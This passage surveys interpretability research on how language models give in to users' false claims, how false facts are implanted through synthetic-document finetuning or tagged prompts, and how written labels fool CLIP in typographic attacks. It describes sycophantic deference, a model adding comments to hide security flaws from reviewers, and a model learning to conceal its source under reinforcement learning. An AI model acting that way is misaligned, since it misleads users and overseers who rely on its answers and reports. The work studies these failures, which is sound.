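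Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with true and false claims, mainly in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats the error. In the early layers, agreement with a false claim and agreement with a true one had almost the same direction (cosine similarity about 0.99). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and a probe could separate the two almost perfectly. Steering could also increase one kind of agreement without much affecting the other.

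This would be good evidence that a sycophantic model represents the user's claim as false if Qwen had generated the agreeing replies itself. But without steering, Qwen agreed with almost none of the false claims in this dataset, because Vennemeyer and colleagues had kept only questions it could answer. The hidden states therefore came mostly from replies it would not have given. A direction that separates the two kinds of agreement may also be an ordinary truth direction, since "18 − 12 = 5" is false no matter who writes it.

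### Where the opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) make a further objection to Pandey's method in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. Comparing wrong opinions with right ones finds heads that respond to whether an opinion is true, which may not be the heads that carry the opinion itself. They add that earlier searches rarely distinguished heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that output the answer, because both matter whenever the answer changes.

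Chen and colleagues used three versions of each science question to separate the effect of a user's opinion from the effect of a change in the answer's letter. The first version had no opinion, the second added a wrong opinion from the user, and the third had no opinion but swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one. Both changes make the model give a new letter. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and kept only questions on which the model gave in to the opinion and changed a correct answer.

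They copied the hidden state at the last token from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus that of the new answer. The share of the original preference that returns is

$$\bar\Delta(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

where the target is the run that receives the copy. If $\Delta$ is 6 in the plain run and −4 with the opinion, a patch that brings it to 1 has restored half of the preference.

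With exchanged letters, patching Llama before layer 17 had almost no effect, so the last token's state contained nothing about the answer until then. With the user's opinion, patching began to restore the right answer at about layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer there, and it then biases the retrieval, as blocking predicts. This explains why the right answer never took a clear lead in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

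Chen and colleagues then patched individual heads. Before layer 17, a few heads had an effect only when the prompt included the user's opinion. Probes on the outputs of these "opinion heads" could identify the user's answer but mostly not the correct one. Later heads had an effect with or without an opinion and encoded whichever answer the model was about to give. Removing a small set of opinion heads eliminated most of Llama's sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, sycophancy depended on more heads.

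The opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most influential were the same when the questions had no lettered options. The overlap was also eight of ten when the user gave his opinion after the model had answered, and when he described his answer without naming it, for instance by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe what may be the next step, though they tested misleading passages rather than a user's opinion. In Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models, a few middle-layer attention heads copy whichever option they attend to. The most influential one in Llama was in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins. Persuasive text changes a feature in the hidden states over the options, which draws the heads' attention to the wrong one. When persuasion succeeded,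 the head's output jumped from the right option to the wrong one instead of drifting between them. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's factual knowledge hasn't gradually degraded. However, a head that selects one of four options would produce a jump even if its input had shifted gradually.

In models of this size, "blocking" describes what happens at the token where the model answers better than "override" does, because the right answer isn't present there for later layers to replace. The model still contains the right answer, which returns when a researcher removes the heads that carry the user's opinion. It is less clear whether the same holds for larger models, or for answers longer than a word or a letter.

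### The user as one source among several

If models gave in to please the user, the same claim should have less effect when someone else makes it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took hard multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make it tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, found most plausible.

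In some versions, the user made the claim by writing "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others, it came from a friend or stranger, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model called. Every kind of source changed some answers. Credible sources changed answers far more often than the user did, and the user changed them more often than the friend or stranger did. When the user attributed the wrong answer to a lookup tool, most models adopted it nearly as often as when the tool returned it directly.

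The models also followed a source more often when its accuracy was given in the prompt as 90% than when it was given as 50% or 20%. When the user and another source endorsed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with whichever seemed more trustworthy, even when that was the other source.

Shapira and colleagues then separated the user's role as a source of information from the user's role as an audience. In one condition, they told the models that the user would see the answer and could reply. In the other, they told them that only a private grader would see it. In both, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim changed the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models could distinguish the two conditions, since they used the difference correctly in a points game where the best move depended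 on whether the user would see the reply.

This makes it unlikely that the models were calculating how to win the user's approval in each conversation, but approval could still have played a role in their training. If people rewarded a model for agreeing with them, it could have learned to give users' claims too much weight, even when no one's approval was at stake. This may be why the models agreed more with the user than with a friend or stranger. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller models, which agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6 percentage points on average.

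Studies of small models disagree about whether a user's expertise matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a user who called himself a beginner had almost as much influence as one who called himself an expert, with differences of at most 4.4 points in any model. Joswin and colleagues found a much larger effect. Llama answered only 15% of the questions correctly after a physician's wrong hint, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had little effect. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, whereas Joswin and colleagues put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. That result alone doesn't show that putting the claim later makes a model more sensitive to rank.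 The studies also differ in who the expert is. A user who praises his own expertise is less convincing than a physician mentioned by someone else, so a model could reasonably treat the two differently.

### Removing a thousand weights

These tests of behaviour show that models treat users and other sources in similar ways, but two separate mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Shapira and colleagues therefore looked for the weights behind sycophancy in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it gave in to a user and estimated how much each weight $w$ contributed, using

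$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

where $\ell$ is the negative log probability of the sycophantic reply. This approximates how much $\ell$ would rise if $w$ were zero. If $w=0.2$ and the derivative is −0.5, the predicted rise is 0.1, which would multiply the reply's probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. They spared the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and of the rest set the 1,000 with the highest average scores to zero. That is about one in ten million.

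| Form of pressure, on new questions | Llama: before / after | Qwen: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion or doubt in familiar wording | 57.4 / 37.5 | 51.3 / 29.4 |
| User hopes for a certain answer | 57.7 / 38.7 | 73.6 / 36.0 |
| User insists after the model has answered | 84.7 / 48.6 | 38.1 / 14.8 |
| User gives an argument | 89.7 / 55.4 | 72.1 / 45.5 |

Each number is the percentage of answers that changed under pressure. Only the wording in the first row appeared in the examples used to choose the weights, so the effect is fairly general. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect. Most other abilities survived, including the ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt.

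Shapira and colleagues selected the weights without using any examples about professors, textbooks or tools, yet pruning them made both models less responsive to those sources too. They then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. This recovered 30% of the original 1,000 weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama. For comparison, selecting from a new sample of sycophancy examples recovered 70% and 85%, and selecting from plain factual questions recovered about 1%.

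The overlap is therefore real but partial, at a little under half of what a perfect match could be expected to give. Some of it may come from the form of the task. The sycophancy and reliable-source examples were both multiple-choice questions that added a claim about one option, whereas the plain factual questions had neither options nor added claims. Weights that favour any option the prompt singles out would therefore appear in both selections. A useful control would add a sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it.

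### Is sycophancy one mechanism?

Even within factual questions, the answer seems to be no. Chen and colleagues tested a user who only says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and names no alternative. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the heads specific to this kind of pushback encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it. This looks more like override than blocking. But the model's first reply had already put the correct answer in the conversation, so the heads could be getting it from there without using anything the model learned in training.

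Earlier searches for sycophancy heads mostly used this kind of pushback. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) examined how much such heads attend to the sentence in which the user challenges the model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looked at the heads in a Gemma 3 model that best predict giving in, and found that they attend mainly to the later part of the dialogue. These results may not apply to a user who states an opinion.

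Agreeing with a user's taste or politics differs from agreeing with their factual mistakes. Pandey found that it uses many of the same heads as factual sycophancy, but that the heads write in a nearly perpendicular direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that factual and opinion sycophancy are more unified in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B. Flattery seems to be even less closely related to factual sycophancy. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, praise for the user had its own direction at every layer. After Shapira and colleagues' pruning, Llama was slightly less positive about people's poems but more positive about their mathematics.

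Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose classifying agreement by motive. They gave a Gemma 2 model 948 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts to assign it one of three personas, whose motive for agreeing was to keep harmony, win favour or avoid conflict. The replies were so alike that a language model given only the text identified the persona in only 57.8% of cases. Linear probes on the hidden states identified it every time from layer 14 onwards.

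That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system prompt described the persona and the probe may have been detecting the description. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations meant to provoke each kind of agreement, and the probes were still 96.7% accurate. But the text of these situations also differs, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing flattery from a threat of conflict. Transfer between the two tests is better evidence. Its accuracy reached 81.7% after they subtracted a constant difference between persona prompts and the rest, so the probes must have detected something common to the descriptions and the situations.

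A common process that the prompt alters in different ways would still fit the results at least as well as three separate mechanisms. The personas used largely the same attention heads, and a single shared direction dominated all three. Adding a persona's directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for the persona who seeks favour, 86% for the one who wants harmony and 40% for the one who avoids conflict. Removing those directions from a run with the persona changed the output by less than 7%. The directions are evidently enough to produce much of each style of agreement, but the model doesn't depend on them.

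### Less deference, less correction

If factual sycophancy and sensible updating share a mechanism, weakening one should weaken the other. Shapira and colleagues measured both after pruning, using claims that contradicted a right answer and claims that corrected a wrong one. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the answer it supported.

| Model and claim | From the user: before / after pruning | From a reliable source: before / after pruning |
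|---|---|---|
| Llama, true claim | 5.91 / 2.95 | 6.14 / 2.86 |
| Llama, false claim | 5.59 / 3.63 | 6.49 / 3.88 |
| Qwen, true claim | 19.06 / 13.29 | 24.86 / 18.72 |
| Qwen, false claim | 16.37 / 9.42 | 24.97 / 15.91 |

A rise of 5.91 would raise an option's probability from 1% to 79%, while a rise of 2.95 would raise it only to 16%. In Llama, pruning removed half or slightly more of the response to true claims but only 35 to 40% of the response to false ones, so it removed a larger share of the useful response than of the harmful one. Pruning worked better in Qwen, where it removed 25 to 30% of the response to true claims and 36 to 42% of the response to false ones.

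Simpler remedies had drawbacks too. A system prompt telling Llama to avoid being overly agreeable reduced the share of answers that changed under familiar pressure from 57.4% to 21.8%, a larger reduction than pruning achieved. But it also lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 62.4% to 37.2%. When Shapira and colleagues applied such prompts to the commercial models, adoption of the user's answer and adoption of a reliable source's answer fell together, with a correlation of 0.87. For the open-weight models, where they also tried steering, the correlation was 0.90.

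The same trade-off appears between models. Claude Opus 5 appeared much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's answer in 21% of cases compared with 78%. These rates include justified corrections, because on half of the questions the model had first been wrong and the user was right. When a credible source endorsed the answer, Opus adopted it in 27% of cases and Sonnet in 98%, so Opus was also much harder to correct. In both models, the user was about four fifths as persuasive as the credible source. Opus therefore seems to have changed its answer less readily than Sonnet without being much better at telling whom to trust.

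## Can a claim in the prompt become something the model treats as its own knowledge?

When a model repeats a false claim from its prompt, researchers usually have to ask the same question without the claim and guess from the answers what the model had learned about the subject. They can remove much of this guesswork by deliberately implanting a fact. Suppose they train one copy of a model on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and give another copy the same claim only in its prompt. They then know where each copy got the claim, and if the copies treat it differently, the cause must be how they received it.

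Training a model on a claim doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that researchers still have to check whether it does, using the same kinds of test as for any other belief.

### Teaching a model something false

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method of training a claim into a model. A language model writes a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true and extracts a few key facts from it. It then lists types of document that might mention each fact, and plans, writes and revises many examples. The model under study trains on about 40,000 of these documents by predicting the next token, as it did with ordinary text in its original training.

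Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. Claude 3.5 Haiku met this standard for many false claims but not for the least plausible ones. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve a physics problem. But when given descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws and asked which was right, it identified the inverse cube law as false.

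Another implanted claim was that human reviewers ignore any code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. The model almost always rejected this claim when asked to compare it with the truth, but it still sometimes acted on it, adding such comments when instructed to hide security flaws in code.

### How deep does the belief go?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measure generalization to related tasks, robustness to challenge, and similarity to genuine knowledge in the hidden states. They tested 24 false facts on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, ranging from plausible news events to inverse-cube gravity, and compared three ways of implanting them:

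- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed the weights that associate a subject with an attribute, such as cakes with 350°F.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model trained on synthetic documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

To test generalization, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on an implanted fact only indirectly. A bakery's maintenance budget, for example, depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. With either prompting or fine-tuning, the model used most of the implanted facts in these tasks. Direct editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed. AlphaEdit changes one association at a time, so the researchers had to break each detailed story into single-sentence claims, and the edits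 didn't combine into a coherent belief.

Prompted and fine-tuned models responded differently to the robustness tests. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false facts, while fine-tuned models gave up only some of the least plausible ones. Longer reasoning didn't help a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B find the error. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did this well on direct questions but poorly when instructed to scrutinize its reasoning, so direct questions alone can't distinguish belief from pretence.

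For the third measure, they trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then counted how often it classified the implanted claim as true and the correct claim as false. This happened for most facts with both prompting and fine-tuning, even though the prompted model was much quicker to give the claim up. A high score on such a probe therefore can't show that a claim has become learned knowledge.

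Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these facts at a time and tested it on the one left out. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the fine-tuned events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five earlier events. The model had learned nothing that contradicted the later events, so its hidden states contained no correct answer for a probe to find.

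The probe's successes are harder to interpret. It relied partly on features that respond to how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have detected the documents' style instead of whether the model represented the facts as false.

A model's response to a claim in a prompt depends on who makes the claim, as the sycophancy experiments showed, but the source seems not to matter in fine-tuning. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, the model learned the false facts about equally well. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that even training on documents that flag a claim as false makes models treat it as true.

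### Training a model to accept whatever is in a tag

Fine-tuning requires a separate training run for each set of facts, which is inconvenient for researchers who want to see how a model behaves under many different beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build a single model that believes any fact placed between special tags in its prompt.

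They started with about 10,000 false facts written by a language model. For each fact they used, they generated up to 500 documents that stated it or took it for granted, and removed any hedging or allusion to the truth. They then put each fact in a tag before its documents and trained Qwen3-8B to predict the documents. Because each set of documents had a different fact, the model could learn the general rule that text following a tag agrees with the tag. The main version used 1,025 facts and nearly 500,000 documents.

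Some of the documents were paired with true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The training data also included ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, along with the original model's answers. These examples taught the model to behave normally when it had no relevant fact to use.

To test the model, Sutradhar and Roger put a new false fact in the tag and measured the belief rate. This is the share of all responses that act on the fact without naming the tag or prompt as its source in either the answer or the written reasoning. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the tagged fact in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the source in only 8%.

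On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. One language model wrote both the training and test facts, which probably raised the rates after training. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after 4,000.

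One response illustrates a high belief rate. The tag said that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. The trained model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, although the date came only from the prompt, and it answered 28 years. But the scoring was sometimes generous. Another response attributed a false date for the invention of Python to "the given account", echoing a phrase in the question, and still counted as belief without citation.

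### Where the training falls short

The new model acted on most kinds of fact nearly as often as models fine-tuned on that one fact when questions concerned the fact's consequences or asked for rough estimates. But it abandoned facts more often than those models when challenged. In a test with 80 facts, a user told the model twice that it was wrong, and it still asserted the fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

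It also did worse on events dated after its original training data ended. With ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, such events are among the easiest to implant. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model attributes these events to the prompt because it has no earlier knowledge of them. If so, it still distinguishes the prompt's claims from its own knowledge when the difference is obvious enough.

Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of tagged facts after training on 1,000 or more, but its belief rate without citations stayed at or below 0.2. It mostly followed the tag openly, so the smaller models' success may not carry over to more capable ones.

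Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate, in some tests to the level of models fine-tuned on the single fact. But the reward was almost identical to the measure of success, so they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more strongly. In one failed run, the model nearly stopped reasoning in writing and its belief rate reached 1.0, which shows how misleading the measure can become.

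### Looking for signs of falsehood inside the model

Because the answers had become hard to trust, Sutradhar and Roger also examined hidden states with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike the logit lens, it first estimates how later layers would transform a middle-layer state. For layer $\ell$, it uses the matrix

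$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Each entry gives the average effect of a small change in one coordinate of the state at position $t$ on one coordinate of the final state at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts, so that the matrix captures what a state generally disposes the model to say, whatever the text. The lens then gives every token a score:

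$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

For example, suppose the final state has two coordinates, the first favouring the word "true" and the second "false", and the later layers swap them on average. The logit lens would decode the middle-layer state $(3,0)$ as "true", while the Jacobian lens would first convert it to $(0,3)$ and decode it as "false". The Jacobian lens is an approximation because the later layers of a real model are not linear. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates this lens mathematically to the best possible linear readout and describes how nonlinear effects make the two differ.

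Sutradhar and Roger took the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer and counted how many were on a list of 50 English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B, measured at the end of the tag, just after the model has read the fact.

| Model | False fact in tag | True fact in tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
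| Fine-tuned on this fact | 0.006 | – |
| Fine-tuned on another fact | 0.324 | – |
| Trained on many tagged facts | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model registered the false facts as false, but the model trained on tagged facts gave almost the same readings for false facts as for true ones. Readings taken while the models were answering showed a similar pattern.

### Belief, or a missing signal?

Sutradhar and Roger take these readings as evidence that the model doesn't internally treat the tagged fact as false. They got the same result after refitting the lens to each trained model. This addresses the simple objection that training changed the form of the hidden states, so that a lens fitted to the original model no longer worked.

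Another possibility is that training weakened the signal without making the model represent the facts as true. To check this, they put false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets in the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model's count was 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models' counts were at most 0.01 with the tag and between 0.31 and 0.34 without it. Training therefore removed about four fifths of the signal even for untagged statements.

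The trained model's general ability to recognize falsehoods declined much less. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various names were real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for real and invented names. The gap was 0.938 for the original model and 0.842 for the trained one. This task differs from judging statements, but the result suggests that the falsity count can fall sharply without a similar change in what the model accepts.

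The count would probably fall whether or not the model believes the tag, because the lens measures what the model is disposed to say, and the training documents never questioned the facts in their tags. A model that learned to predict such documents would be less disposed to produce words like "false" after a tag, even if it still represented the fact as false in some other way. It could be tracking the situation the tag describes or playing the role of someone who believes the fact.

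The lens could easily miss a correct answer that the model still represents. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few lens directions can reconstruct only a part of a hidden state that accounts for at most 10% of its variance. Anthropic reports that this part is not involved in recalling simple facts. The result also depends on which words the readout uses. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one lens readout had a median AUROC of only 0.531 for predicting when a model would output a particular marker, while a readout based on an extended set of words reached 0.717.

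If a low falsity count reflected belief, the model should keep facts with lower counts more often when challenged. Before reinforcement learning, the count was no better than guessing at separating facts the model sometimes kept from those it always abandoned (AUROC 0.47). After reinforcement learning, the count did carry some information (AUROC 0.79). But abandoning a fact doesn't prove that a model never believed it, since models also give up correct answers when users insist.

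Without the tag, the trained model answered questions about these facts much as the original model did. Its weights therefore still support the correct answers, and a tagged fact remains an input claim even when the model's output describes it as a memory. It is unclear whether the model still retrieves the correct answer when the tag is present or whether the tag prevents this, as a user's mistaken opinion seems to do.

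Two further tests would help. A researcher could put the false date for Apple in the tag and measure the falsity count over a statement of the true date. If the count rose, the model would be using the tagged fact to judge other statements, not just no longer flagging tagged ones as false. But a model that only followed the described situation would also pass this test. A researcher could also train a probe to separate true from false facts inside the tag, then apply it to new facts, much as Slocum and colleagues did with their stricter probe. If the probe succeeded on facts the model originally represented as false, the hidden states would still distinguish them from true ones, even though the lens showed no sign of it.

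## When a picture contains words, does the model represent the object or the label?

A false claim can also reach a model through a picture. If someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple and photographs the apple, the picture includes a written claim that the apple is something else. The apple is part of the described situation and the label is an input claim, so both sides of the conflict come from the input. Unlike a false article about Lyon, the label doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training. The model has learned what apples look like, but only the picture can show whether this particular object is one.

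### How a model turns a picture into vectors

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces a single vector, and the two vectors have the same length. If $x$ is the picture's vector and $y$ the caption's, CLIP scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Training on pictures and captions from the internet adjusts both encoders so that each picture scores higher with its own caption than with other pictures' captions. *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025) describes the result as a shared space in which pairs with similar meanings have a high cosine similarity. To classify a photograph, a researcher writes one caption for each class, such as "an image of an apple", and takes the class whose caption scores highest.

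In many versions of CLIP, the image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes these vectors through layers of attention and perceptrons, much as a language model does with tokens. An extra "class token" collects information from the patches, and its final state is used to produce a single vector for the whole picture.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, usually keeps the vectors of the individual patches. A small perceptron converts them into the same form as the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes them together with the prompt. A word in the picture therefore reaches the language model in the vectors of the patches that contain it, and the model has to recognize the word before it can use it.

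### One neuron for a thing and its name

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined single neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder, mainly in a mid-sized version that uses a convolutional network instead of a transformer. Many neurons responded to the same subject in different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another, which OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls a finance neuron, responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

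Goh and colleagues suspected that such neurons would make CLIP confuse objects with words, so they put wrong labels on household items. CLIP classified an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod. When they laid the same word over a picture of a meerkat, the classifier gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

The written word didn't have to be the name of a class. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also reports a test with linear classifiers, which take CLIP's image vectors as input and use no captions. Adding the word "meow" to the test pictures made the classifier label 46.5% of them as Siamese cats. Since the word had no caption to match in spelling, it probably acted through features it shares with pictures of cats. Goh and colleagues compare these errors to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's letters when the word names a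 different colour.

Invented numbers show why a shared neuron makes the object and the label hard to separate.

| Photograph | Apple neuron | iPod neuron | Lettering neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| iPod | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If each caption's score is the value of the neuron for its class, the labelled apple scores 3 as an apple and 5 as an iPod, so it is classified as an iPod. The iPod neuron has the same value for a real iPod as for the written word, so a probe that reads only this neuron can't distinguish the object from a claim about it. A probe that reads the whole vector can also use the lettering neuron. Subtracting that neuron's value from the iPod score leaves 5 for the real iPod and 1 for the labelled apple. CLIP has neurons that respond to spelling, including one for strings like "-ing", so its vectors may contain enough information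 to separate objects from labels.

Training on captions does little to teach CLIP to make that correction. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) suggests that the confusion arises because the text on products and signs usually appears next to the thing it names. This is the Paris problem again, since a network can match a tin of peas labelled "peas" to its caption equally well by recognizing the peas or by reading the word. Shared neurons may not require joint training on pictures and captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) reports them in a language model that had learned only from text before it received images.

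CLIP's choice of "iPod" is also weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks, because CLIP had to pick from a list of class names and none described an apple with a label on it. A caption that mentions an iPod matches the label in the photograph.

### Separating the word from the object

Materzyńska and colleagues first tested how closely CLIP's image encoder connects words and things by comparing photographs with pictures of printed class names, without using the text encoder. The image encoder matched 10.6% of ImageNet photographs to the right printed word out of 1,000, which is far better than chance but far below the 56.7% it achieved with ordinary captions. CLIP could also match pictures of nonsense strings to the same strings as text, finding the right one among 20,000 in 62% of cases, so it must be able to process letters without relying on a word's meaning.

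They then looked for the part of CLIP's 512-dimensional vector that carries written words. They trained a matrix $W$ that projects the vector onto fewer dimensions, with a penalty on

$$\lVert I - WW^{\top} \rVert$$

This penalty keeps the rows of $W$ perpendicular and of length one, so the projection discards some directions without distorting the rest. The training data included ImageNet photographs, the same photographs with a random word or nonsense string added, and pictures of the added text alone. One version of $W$, called "forget to spell", was trained to place the photograph with added text close to the original photograph and far from the picture of the text alone. Another, "learn to spell", was trained to do the opposite.

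The spelling version used only 64 dimensions. Given a photograph with a real word added, it picked the right word from about 20,000 in 90% of cases, compared with 63% for the full vector, but it classified only 0.2% of the objects correctly. The forgetting version used 256 dimensions. It raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with handwritten labels, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%.

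The separation was also incomplete. Adding text to ImageNet photographs lowered the original CLIP's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the projected version's by 10. The text may cause some of that remaining loss by covering part of the object.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the components that put the written word into the vector. They studied five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Using photographs with an added word that named a different class, they trained one probe at each layer to predict the object and another to predict the word. The object probes' accuracy rose gradually across the layers, while the word probes' accuracy rose rather suddenly in the second half. By the last layer, the word probe was over 99% accurate in every model.

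They scored each attention head $h$ by the share of its attention that went from the class token to patches with text:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

$A_{h,t}(x)$ is head $h$'s attention to patch $t$ in picture $x$. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to text patches, 0.1 to other patches and the rest to the class token, that picture adds 0.75 to the head's score. Hufe and colleagues went through the heads from the highest score down and stopped each one from writing to the class token if this improved accuracy on labelled photographs. They ended the search before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full point, or after ten heads in a row failed to help.

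The method selected between 8 and 29 heads, at most about a tenth of the total. Removing them from the five models raised accuracy on the labelled version of a 100-class ImageNet set by 17 to 22 points and changed accuracy on the ordinary version by less than one point. In a medical model that classifies skin lesions, misleading words lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads brought it back to 81.4%. However, the altered OpenCLIP models were 8 to 30 points worse at recognizing words in pictures.

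Hufe and colleagues also tried blurring the text in the picture before CLIP processed it. In the smallest model, removing the selected heads recovered over 90% of the accuracy that blurring did. In the second-largest, it recovered only about two thirds, so some of the word's influence must have bypassed those heads.

Attention alone may be a poor guide, because a head can attend to text without passing on anything about the word. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore took account of what each head carries. They drew random directions in the space of a head's output. For one such direction, let $V_j$ be how much of it patch $j$ supplies, and let $F_i=\sum_j A_{ij}V_j$ be how much reaches token $i$. The effect of slightly raising the head's attention score $s_{ij}$ for patch $j$ is

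$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(V_j - F_i)$$

If a head splits its attention equally between a text patch with $V=4$ and a background patch with $V=0$, then $F=2$, and the attributions are 1 for the text patch and −1 for the background patch. The method keeps only the positive values, measures how strongly they fall on text rather than the rest of the picture, and averages the result over the random directions. By default, it selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. It requires 1,280 pictures with text at known positions, doesn't require object labels, and takes under a minute.

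All three studies tested their methods on the photographs with handwritten labels, though Liu and colleagues list slightly fewer photographs. The table gives averages over five models for the two studies of heads.

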